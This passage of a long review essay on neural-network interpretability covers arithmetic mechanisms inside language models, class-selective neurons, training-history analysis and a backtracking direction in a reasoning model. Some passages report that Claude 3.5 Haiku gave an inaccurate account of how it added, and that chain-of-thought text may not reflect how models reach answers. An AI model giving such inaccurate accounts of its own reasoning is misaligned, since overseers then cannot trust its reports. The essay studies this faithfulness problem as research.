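
new P(answer) ∝ old P(answer) × e^(reward/β)

In the example, the right answer gets a probability of 0.64 if β is 1 and 0.97 if β is 0.25. The old probabilities play the same role in this formula as the frequency of "own" did in Bayes' rule, so even a model perfectly optimised under such a penalty would still favour probable text to some extent. This may be one reason why o1 remained sensitive to probability, though OpenAI has not said whether it used a penalty of this form.

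The name of a training stage can also be misleading. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement methods, including one in which a model writes answers, the answers that earn no reward are thrown away, and the model is trained on the rest by next-word prediction. The loss formula is still the one for next-word prediction, but the text to predict now consists of successful answers, so training selects for success.

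In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the journal version of their study, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) justify leaving out later training on the grounds that next-word prediction takes up most of the training time. This was a reasonable starting point, but a short stage can have large effects. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) compared models before and after the later stages. On a test of following instructions, answers that the models gave a higher probability were less often correct before the later training, while the relationship was weakly positive after it. On mathematics problems, the relationship was strongly positive both before and after. But choosing more probable answers to the same question did not reliably improve accuracy, so even in mathematics probability is a poor substitute for correctness.

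Later training can also select for things that nobody intended. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* follows the open model Olmo-3 through its later training stages and reports that it became less safe after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A study summarised by MATS, a research training programme, traced odd behaviour in models such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1 to unbalanced batches of data in their later training. The models had learned accidental features of each batch. A list of the developers' objectives would not include these features, just as the description "trained to add" left out the penalty on weights.

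A model's chain of thought may not do what it appears to do. It reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, and many users take it for one. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes experiments that cast doubt on this. In one, 30 to 60 per cent of the steps had hardly any effect on the answers to mathematics questions, and removing half of them barely reduced accuracy. In another, strings of dots could replace readable steps. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks the text mainly helps a model retrieve something close to a solution from what it absorbed in training. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that the critics tested obsolete models, and that the company's current ones reason as a human would. The method clearly works, since a reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. But a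 correct proof does not show how the model found it, just as a correct sum did not show whether a network had used the clock or the pizza algorithm.

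## Arithmetic inside language models

Language models are trained to predict the next word, which rewards them for adding only where a sum occurs in the training text, but they learn to add anyway. An investigator who assumed that they contain an adding device would probably look for the method taught at school. To add 36 and 59 in columns, a student adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down 5, carries 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The investigator would expect to find a part that adds two digits and a part that holds the carry, working through the digits from right to left.

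This method is awkward for a language model. Meta's Llama 3 treats every number from 0 to 999 as a single token, so it has to produce "95" in one pass through its layers and cannot write the 5 first. A model that writes one digit at a time starts with the 9, which depends on a carry from a digit it has not yet written.

### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion weights) and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They ran a model on a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one part's activations with those from a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the model then favoured 38 over 158, the part mattered. In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads copied the numbers to the final position, and neurons in the second half of the network turned them into an answer. About 200 neurons per layer,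 or 1.5 per cent, were enough for this second step.

Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result left a particular remainder when divided by some number. Each rule is too broad to give the answer alone, but several together can. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 165, and a third raises those that end in 8. Only 158 gets a higher score from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and contrast it with both a general algorithm and a table of memorised sums.

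A program matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one rule. The test was lenient, because the researchers drew up the list of rules after looking at the neurons and counted an overlap of 60 per cent as a match. The ablations are better evidence. Removing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the affected problems, as one would expect if other rules also contributed to the right answer.

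The researchers also examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. The rules accumulated gradually and accounted for most of the model's arithmetic from the first checkpoint that could add well. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism, unlike in the small networks trained on modular addition, which memorised answers before they learned a general method.

### Numbers on a helix

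Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. In their account, a model represents a number *a* by its size and by its position on four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

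A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each number is a step. With four circles the shape is harder to picture, but the principle is the same. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle, as in the clock algorithm of the small networks. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it says about the sum |
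|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The extra circles again help separate neighbouring answers. The answers 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with a period of 100, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with a period of 2.

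Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the account by replacing GPT-J's activations for one of the numbers with the corresponding point on the helix. At the best layer, this restored 86 per cent as much of the right answer's score as the real activations did, compared with 37 per cent for a polynomial with the same number of terms. They also described the inputs of 4,587 important neurons as sums of waves. Using these descriptions in place of the real inputs gave about 75 per cent of the performance.

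However, they could not isolate the step in which the model combines two helices into the helix for the sum, though they suspect it uses trigonometric identities. Their evidence is therefore stronger for how the numbers enter the calculation and how the answer leaves it than for the addition itself. They also accept that the clock could be "one method of an ensemble". The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

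The waves alone would be poor evidence of a mechanism for adding. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. One network of an older type had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a simple classifier could not read a number's last digit from the older network's embeddings. The case for the helix therefore depends on the replacement experiments.

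### Two routes to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, computes a single sum. Individual neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret, and followed which features influenced which others.

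They found two main routes for 36 + 59. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for a first number ending in 6 and a second number ending in 9 activated a feature for that pair of digits, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Later features combined the two results into 95.

Neither route carries a 1, because the estimate makes carrying unnecessary. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. In this simplified version, the method works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by ten. The real model is less fragile because it also has features of intermediate precision.

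The network's design helps explain why it needs a feature for the pair 6 and 9. A simple unit adds an input from the first number to an input from the second and becomes active if the total is high enough. A unit that detected every sum equal to 5 would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But together, the totals for those two sums use the same four inputs as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of these would also activate the unit, though neither equals 5. The model therefore has to recognise particular pairs before it can represent their sum.

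Researchers at Anthropic checked the routes by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so this account of the routes is evidently a simplification.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. In another text, the feature helped to predict when an astronomical measurement ended. A system trained to predict text can use the same small sum wherever it helps, and an investigator who thought of the system as a calculator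 would have no reason to expect this.

### One mechanism or several

The three accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that reads the circle with a period of 10 could look like a rule for sums ending in 5, and one that reads the line could look like a rule for a range of sums. The helix would then describe how the model stores numbers, and the rules would describe what individual neurons do with them. Haiku's two routes are also a small bag of rules, connected in order.

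Nikankin and colleagues think waves are only part of the mechanism, and some of Haiku's features, such as one for sums that begin with 9, do not fit the four periods well. It is also unclear whether the model builds one representation of the sum that later neurons use, as in the helix account, or whether many neurons promote the answer independently. To help settle this, researchers could change the helix for the sum and check whether all the rules change accordingly.

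The figures for how much each account explains measure different things, so they cannot be compared directly. Nikankin and colleagues report that their circuit recovered 96 per cent of the right answer's score, but it included whole layers, so the figure is better evidence of where the addition takes place than of how. The 75 per cent for the helix concerns a selected set of neurons in one model. There is no comparable figure for Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are success cases.

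### What happened to the carry

These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Most newer studies have also used small open models, though Fu and colleagues found that the last digits of numbers are easy to read from the embeddings of models with up to 671 billion weights. This suggests large models represent numbers in a similar way, but not that they add in the same way.

Some later work supports part of the schoolbook picture. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in several models, including Llama 3. While a model was adding 347 and 231, they replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512, and the answer changed from 578 to 573. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, such swaps worked as intended for 51 per cent of additions with the units group, 33 per cent with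 the tens and 68.5 per cent with the hundreds. In a small, informal check, they found that a neuron for even results belonged to the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. Some of the heuristics may therefore be parts of a digit-by-digit method.

But the groups did not handle carrying, so something outside them must. When the new units digit should have added 1 to the tens, the model usually changed the units and left the tens unchanged.

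Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked for it in Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit at a time, while it added three ten-digit numbers. From the activations, they could read both the sum of a column's digits and the carry into it with more than 96 per cent accuracy. But the model seemed to hold the carry as a continuous quantity. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the quantity that reaches the hundreds is

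14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

and the carry is the whole number below it, 1. If the model's estimate of this quantity is noisy, it should make most of its mistakes near whole numbers. With the noise that Wen and colleagues inferred (a standard deviation of 0.05), the chance of an error is about 34 per cent at 1.02 and practically zero at 1.51. The real errors did cluster near whole numbers. Like Haiku's first route, this is an estimate of size that does the work of a carry.

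Wen and colleagues tested whether the model uses this estimate by pushing activations in the last layer from the typical state for one digit towards the state for the next, and the output changed accordingly. But by the last layer the model has almost finished choosing a digit, so the push might have acted on that choice and not on the carry. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested Olmo-3-7B more strictly by changing a carry and checking whether exactly the right digit of the answer changed. The most successful method produced this change in 12.5 per cent of 64 cases, and another never did. Dalton adds that no earlier study had found a mechanism that let researchers change a digit and have the model update the resulting carry correctly. The failures might be due to the methods, but nobody has yet shown how these models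 carry.

Other work suggests that the rules are fairly general. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama models used many of the same neurons for written sums, word problems and computer code. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activations may already have contained the answer, however, which makes this result weaker evidence that the rules are general.

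### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Tracing showed that the same features were active in this conversation as when the model was given only the sum, so the reply was right about adding 6 and 9 but wrong about the rest. According to the researchers, the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through a separate process that gave it no description of the method it had learned.

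*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that models generally produce explanations through a further computation, which starts from the answer and need not involve whatever produced it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) nevertheless reports that explanations improved predictions of what models would do in related cases by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But someone who believed Haiku's account would correctly predict its answer to nearly every easy sum and still be wrong about its method. An investigator who already expected column addition would find the account especially convincing because it confirms that expectation.

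### Could a bag of rules be good design?

A defender of the optimality assumption can reply that column addition is best for a person with a pencil, not for a system with a fixed number of layers and many other tasks. Approximate rules that run in parallel need few steps and can also serve for dates and tables. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that many parallel mechanisms can make a model more efficient, robust and accurate. Preliminary measurements by Kantamneni and Tegmark offer some support. They suggest that GPT-J would be considerably less accurate if it added using only its linear representation of size, because that representation is noisy.

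Written reasoning is also consistent with the reply. A model that writes out its steps gets another pass through its layers for every token, so the limit on layers matters less. Olmo-3 often writes out carries, and Dalton found that after the final stage of training, blocking its access to these statements changed its later predictions more than blocking random ones did. But the model might write out carries only because its training text contains worked sums, so this is weak evidence that the limit on layers explains the rules.

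The reply does not easily explain GPT-J's mistakes. GPT-J has 28 layers and gets about one in five of these sums wrong, while Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers and gets one in fifty wrong. Four extra layers seem unlikely to account for the difference, especially since adding two-digit numbers in columns takes only a few steps. However, the models also differ in training and in the design of their neurons.

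The training objective may explain this better. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model raised its probability for the right answer from 0.8 to 1, its average loss would fall by only 0.22/10,000, or about 0.00002. Using the same neurons for something else might easily reduce the loss more. This remains a guess without measurements of that reduction.

Researchers could test the reply by training models that differ only in their number of layers. If too few layers explain the rules, deeper models should rely more on carrying. They could also train models of one size on texts with different amounts of arithmetic, to see whether competition from other tasks matters. The most direct test would be to replace the arithmetic neurons with an equally large column adder and train the model a little further. Researchers would then compare its sums and its predictions of ordinary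 text with those of a model that had the same extra training but kept its rules. If the new model added better and predicted text just as well, the bag of rules was not close to the best available design.

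## Class-selective neurons in image classifiers

The arithmetic rules in Pythia-6.9B built up gradually and seem to have had the same function throughout training, but not every part has such a simple history. An image classifier is a network that takes a picture and assigns a probability to each class in a fixed list, such as cats or lorries. Some neurons in these networks respond strongly to one class and hardly at all to any other. An investigator who found a neuron that responded only to cats would naturally call it a cat detector and assume that it is necessary for recognising cats.

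### Removing the detectors

Dennett had described a network that could do without its "dog unit", but he named no real one. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tried the experiment on three. One network classified handwritten digits, one sorted the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, and one sorted the photographs of ImageNet into a thousand. For each neuron, the researchers calculated

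selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where *m* is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and *r* is its average activity for all the others. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

They then silenced neurons one at a time and recorded how much the loss on new images rose. If selective neurons did the classifying, silencing them should have raised the loss most. In the digit network, a neuron's selectivity was almost unrelated to the rise in loss (a correlation of 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 networks, silencing more selective neurons tended to raise the loss less (a correlation of −0.428), mainly because of the early layers. In the ImageNet network, silencing selective neurons raised the loss no more than silencing others.

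However, a small change in overall loss can hide a large effect on one class. Suppose a network recognises 80 per cent of cats, and silencing one neuron makes it miss them all. With a thousand equally common classes, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.08 percentage points. With ten classes it falls by 8 points, so this objection is much weaker for the other two networks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe a follow-up by Bolei Zhou and colleagues that measured each class separately. Silencing selective neurons did reduce accuracy for particular classes, though not always for the class the neuron responded to most, and accuracy for other classes often rose, compensating for the loss.

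Silencing one neuron at a time can also miss a function that several neurons share. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites work in which silencing two neurons together often did more damage than the sum of the two separate effects. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), experiments that silenced neurons cumulatively suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. Similarly, in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), silencing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected an audio network's classifications more than silencing 26 random ones.

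### Training networks to do without them

Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation by changing what training rewarded. Their networks minimised

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective neurons and a positive one rewards them. If a network needs selective neurons to classify images, the penalty should make it less accurate.

For ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on new images from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. Accuracy dropped below its original level only when selectivity fell under about 0.10. The penalty did not improve the accuracy of two other networks, trained on CIFAR-10. ResNet20 kept its accuracy with 2.5 times less selectivity, and lost about 2 percentage points when the penalty removed nearly all of it. VGG16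 lost half a percentage point when its selectivity fell to a fifth of its original level. Rewarding selectivity lowered every network's accuracy, and with the strongest reward ResNet18's fell to about 25 per cent.

The penalty could have spread each detector over several neurons instead of removing it, so that a combination was selective even though no single neuron was. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased.

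These results count against the function assumption, because the networks could classify images nearly as well, or better, with far fewer of the parts that seemed to do the classifying. It is less clear whether the results count against optimality. ResNet18 had more selectivity than was best for classifying new images, but training minimises the loss on the training images, so the network may still have been close to the optimum for that objective.

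### Useful in the first epoch

If networks can manage without selective neurons, it is puzzling that training produces them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for the reason by studying ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, as it trained on ImageNet. Training lasted 90 epochs, or passes through all the training images.

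Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell to a lower level in the early and intermediate layers and settled there, but it stayed high in the last block of layers. Silencing the most selective neurons in the early and intermediate layers generally did more damage in the first few epochs than later.

Ranadive and colleagues then applied a very strong penalty on selectivity in those layers (α = −20). When the penalty began at the start of training, the network was clearly less accurate. When it began after five epochs, or even one, accuracy barely fell. This is compatible with Leavitt and Morcos's results, because a mild penalty (α = −1) made little difference whenever it began.

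Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons are crude shortcuts the network uses early in training. At the start of training, the early and late layers represent images in similar ways, so a neuron near the input that happens to respond most to cats can influence the network's answer almost directly. Later, the layers' representations diverge and the network learns better features. This explanation is speculative, and the researchers say they do not know how the early selectivity helps training.

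They call the selective neurons in the finished network "vestigial". The word fits fairly well, since selectivity in most layers shrank after the first epochs and came to matter less. But neurons in the last block stay selective and remain important. In the other layers, silencing random neurons did more damage than silencing selective ones even in the first epochs, so by that test the selective neurons there were never the most important. A network that trained under the strong penalty for only four epochs caught up by about epoch 20, which suggests that early selectivity helps training but isn't indispensable. The measurements are also averages over blocks of layers, so they don't show that the neurons that are selective at the end are the same ones that were selective at the beginning.

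The comparison with evolution is even looser. A whale's pelvis is a remnant of one that supported legs in the whale's ancestors, whereas training modifies a single network step by step. A closer parallel might be the navel, which is left over from an individual's own development. Mutations also occur whether or not they help, but each training step is calculated to reduce the loss, so training may find a new use for an idle part more easily than evolution can. Researchers can also retrain a network from a checkpoint with one thing changed, which they cannot do with a whale's evolution.

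### Saphra's case against "interpretability creationism"

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks researchers rely far too much on finished networks. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), she compares these researchers to the Europeans who for centuries admired small birds for their hospitality to cuckoo chicks. Because the Europeans didn't know how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved, they found it hard to see that the birds were being tricked. Someone who examines only a finished network can similarly invent a pleasing story about any part that looks meaningful. The part might be a leftover or a side effect of training, or it might have been needed for another part to develop, or have competed with one.

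This is close to Gould and Lewontin's complaint, but interpretability researchers can silence a part and see what happens, which was not possible for most of the stories about animals. Saphra answers that ablation at the end of training can also mislead, because it puts the network into a state that never occurred during training, and other parts may malfunction because they had adapted to the missing one. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she describes a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the model without having the function that the result suggests. Ablation can therefore make a leftover part look essential, and redundancy can hide the importance of a part that is essential.

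Saphra also tells Quanta that networks perform better if researchers prevent highly selective neurons from developing. A moderate penalty on selectivity did improve ResNet18, but ResNet20 and VGG16 did not improve, and a strong penalty from the start of training made ResNet-50 worse. The example is good evidence that training history matters, but weaker evidence that selective neurons hold networks back.

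She proposes repeating any analysis on several checkpoints. She had needed to do this herself when she and her colleagues trained text classifiers from different random starting points and found that the results fell into distinct clusters, which differed in how they handled new kinds of text. The networks in the worse cluster might have been trapped there, or they might have been slower and would eventually join the better one. Checkpoints showed that networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some others moved to the better cluster.

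Saphra concedes that some claims need no training history. Long before Darwin, people knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood. Her third example, that brains are refrigerators, is a joke about how wrong such judgements can be. Researchers can likewise establish from a finished network that a neuron is active when some property is present, or that a layer contains some information. These claims describe what a part responds to or contains, but not what it is for. She also accepts that establishing causes requires interventions, not just watching a network train.

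### Attention to grammar

Saphra argues that if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should arise together. Her main example comes from a study she co-wrote, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), in which the team trained BERT, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words in a text. In such models, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, one head might connect a verb to its object, and another a noun to its adjectives.

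In all the training runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and the attention pattern appeared abruptly at the start of this drop. Just afterwards, the models began to improve quickly on a test of whether they gave the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

This order of events suggests that the pattern helped to produce the ability, but something else could have caused both. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

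| Treatment of the attention pattern | Loss (lower is better) | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

When the pattern was suppressed throughout training, the abrupt improvement in grammar did not occur. This is better evidence than ablation, because the network had all of training to adapt to the pattern's absence and still did worse.

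Chen and colleagues call the pattern necessary for grammatical ability, which is too strong. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the models without the pattern still learned a good deal of grammar, and the researchers accept that these models found other ways to represent some of it. The penalty may also have done harm simply by steering attention away from the words most useful for predicting a hidden one. Among models trained normally from different random starts, those with more of the pattern were not better at grammar.

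The results of the other two treatments fit poorly with the optimality assumption. Encouraging attention to grammar throughout training gave the worst loss of all, though an investigator who thought it was the best design might expect more of it to be better. Suppressing it briefly helped a little. Chen and colleagues think that attention to grammar competes with another useful strategy, which the network learns sooner when that attention is absent. However, the difference on the grammar test could have been due to chance, and the advantage faded in longer training runs.

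### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

Chen and colleagues knew which pattern to look for. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, which does not require knowing the pattern in advance. A crosscoder is an additional network that learns to describe the activations from many checkpoints with one shared list of features. Each feature has its own strength at each checkpoint, so researchers can see when it appears and fades.

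They applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Some features existed in the random, untrained network and gradually decayed. Most of the others began to form about 1,000 steps into the 143,000-step training run, and more complex ones tended to peak later (correlation 0.31). Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

One test used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the model has to match the verb to "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk" and where they end. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor to the right answer at different points in training. A feature can therefore stop being the largest contributor without disappearing, which an investigator could not discover from the last checkpoint alone.

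A feature's persistence does not show that the network still uses it, since it could be a leftover. The features also depend on the crosscoder that finds them. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how networks lose earlier skills, warns against treating crosscoder features as the true features.

### Comparing a trained network with a random one

Researchers more often use sparse autoencoders, which produce a similar list of features for a single network. To check whether the features are meaningful, they commonly ask a language model to describe each one based on passages where it is active, then test whether the description identifies other such passages.

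In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia models and on versions of them with random weights. The scores were often similar, especially for the larger models. A random network can't have learned a function for any of its parts, so a good score does not show that a feature has a learned function.

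One possible explanation is that the structure comes from the text. A rare word produces distinctive activations even in a random network, so a feature can correspond to that word and be easy to describe. Features in the later layers of trained networks did respond to a wider variety of tokens than those in random networks, which mostly responded to one or a few. Heap and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders can find structure that training produced, but they object that the usual scores do not distinguish it from structure that was already there before training.

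Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed at random values either the directions of its features or the pattern of when those features were active. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They did just as well when researchers used the features to edit a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72), so even a successful intervention may be only weak evidence that the features are the right ones. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

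### Hidden, not erased

An investigator can also go wrong in the other direction and conclude that a feature is gone because it no longer affects the output. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in tiny networks that compress 16 numbers into four and then reconstruct them. After ordinary training, they trained the networks to stop reporting one of the 16, which they called B. Each output follows the rule

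output = the larger of 0 and (score + bias)

where the score depends on the input and the bias is a fixed number that the network learns. Say that the score is 0.5 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. With a bias of −0.6, the output is 0 in both cases, so B seems to have been forgotten. With a bias of −0.2, the output is 0.3 when B is present and 0 when it is absent. The score distinguished the two cases all along.

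The researchers measured how often an input with B gave a higher output than one without it, counting ties as half. After the suppression the figure was 0.505, about chance. Restoring a single bias to its earlier value raised it to 0.815. The recovery was only partial, since at a threshold that gave about 1 per cent false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5 per cent of the inputs that contained B.

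In that experiment, the part of the network that compresses the input could not change during the suppression, so it necessarily kept its information about B. When this part could change at the same rate as the rest, restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501), and a linear test of the four compressed numbers found almost no trace of B. A more flexible test still detected it, with a score of 0.72 compared with 0.93 before the suppression. A feature can therefore remain in a network even when the output no longer responds to it and an attempt to recover it fails, although networks with fewer than 150 adjustable numbers may be a poor guide to language models.

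## A reasoning model that reuses a direction from its base model

A network can also contain a feature before its output responds to it. Reasoning models often backtrack in their chains of thought. They express doubt about a step, often starting with a word such as "Wait", and go back to try something else. Base models, which have only been trained to predict the next word, rarely do this. But in at least one case, the further training that produced a reasoning model seems to have built backtracking partly on a direction that its base model already had.

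### Finding the direction

The base model was Llama 3.1-8B. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained it further to imitate the reasoning of a larger model, R1, a method known as distillation. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, had the distilled model answer 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to label the sentences in which it backtracked. They then calculated

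direction = average activations shortly before backtracking − average activations before sentences in general

"Shortly before" meant 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually around the start of the previous sentence, before the model wrote "Wait". The researchers also had the base model read the same texts and calculated a second direction from its activations.

The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, so the angle between them was about 42 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of this model's layers, would almost always score between −0.05 and 0.05. But comparing with random directions makes the result look more impressive than it is, because the distilled model started from the base model's weights and both models read the same texts.

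The stronger evidence comes from adding the directions to the models' activations at layer 10 of 32 as they generated text. The base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as reliably as the reasoning model's own direction did, but neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore had a direction that produces backtracking only in the reasoning model.

Ward and colleagues' graphs show how often the models wrote "wait" or "hmm", which is a rough measure of backtracking. GPT-4o judged 63 per cent of the sentences with these words to be real backtracking when no direction was added, and 48 per cent at the strongest setting checked. If the word count rose tenfold, real backtracking would therefore have risen only seven or eight times. When the researchers judged the sentences themselves, they accepted about 83 per cent.

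### Does the direction just promote a word?

There is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the direction makes the word "wait" more likely and the reasoning model then continues from that word. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying its final activations by a set of weights for that word. If the direction lined up with the weights for "wait" or "but", adding it would directly raise the scores of those words. The base model's layer-10 direction did not line up with those weights. Directions from later layers did, but they were worse at producing backtracking.

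This rules out a direct effect on the score of "wait", but not an indirect one. The model does write "wait", so something in the more than 20 layers between layer 10 and the output must raise the word's score.

To check whether any disturbance would make the model backtrack, the researchers tried adding random noise, adding the average activation, amplifying the existing activations, and adding directions calculated from sentences that set up a problem or made a deduction. All had weaker effects, though noise did make the model write "wait" noticeably more often in text that remained coherent. The noise may have caused slips that the model then went back to correct, but nobody has tested this.

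### What the direction did before

Nobody knows what the direction does in the base model. Ward and colleagues suspect it represents a more abstract concept that the two models use differently. It was present in many passages without backtracking, and the reasoning model sometimes backtracked without it, so it is probably one of several signals. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), which compares the same two models, also found a small set of features that make "wait" more or less likely. Some are linked to restarting or recalling knowledge, others to expressing uncertainty or double-checking.

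The direction's original function may have been to represent uncertainty. A passage that sounds doubtful tends to continue differently from one that sounds sure, so representing doubt should help a model predict text. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support from three larger reasoning models. Each time a model proposed an answer, they had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and they calculated a direction from the difference between high and low ratings. In Olmo 3 32B, adding this direction lowered the probability of a backtracking word straight after an answer by 22 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36.

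A direction calculated from backtracking changed backtracking about as much, but had far less effect on stated confidence. This suggests that confidence influences backtracking and not the reverse. But Cheng and colleagues did not test base models, so it is unknown whether their direction and the one in Llama are related. Researchers could test this by calculating a confidence direction in Llama 3.1-8B and adding it to the distilled version.

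Even the function of backtracking, which appears to be correcting mistakes, is not obvious. In 84 to 89 per cent of the responses that Cheng and colleagues studied, the model proposed only one distinct answer, and it proposed that answer five to nine times on average. Returning to an answer can be a useful check even if the answer doesn't change, but an investigator who assumed that every return was a correction would usually be wrong.

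### An old signal with a new effect

If Ward and colleagues are right, the direction existed before it had a role in backtracking, so that role doesn't explain why it is there. The explanation has to come from next-word prediction, much as neuronal recycling explains the reading area partly by what the tissue did before. The direction may not even have changed its function. It might represent doubt in both models, in which case the later training taught the model to respond to it differently.

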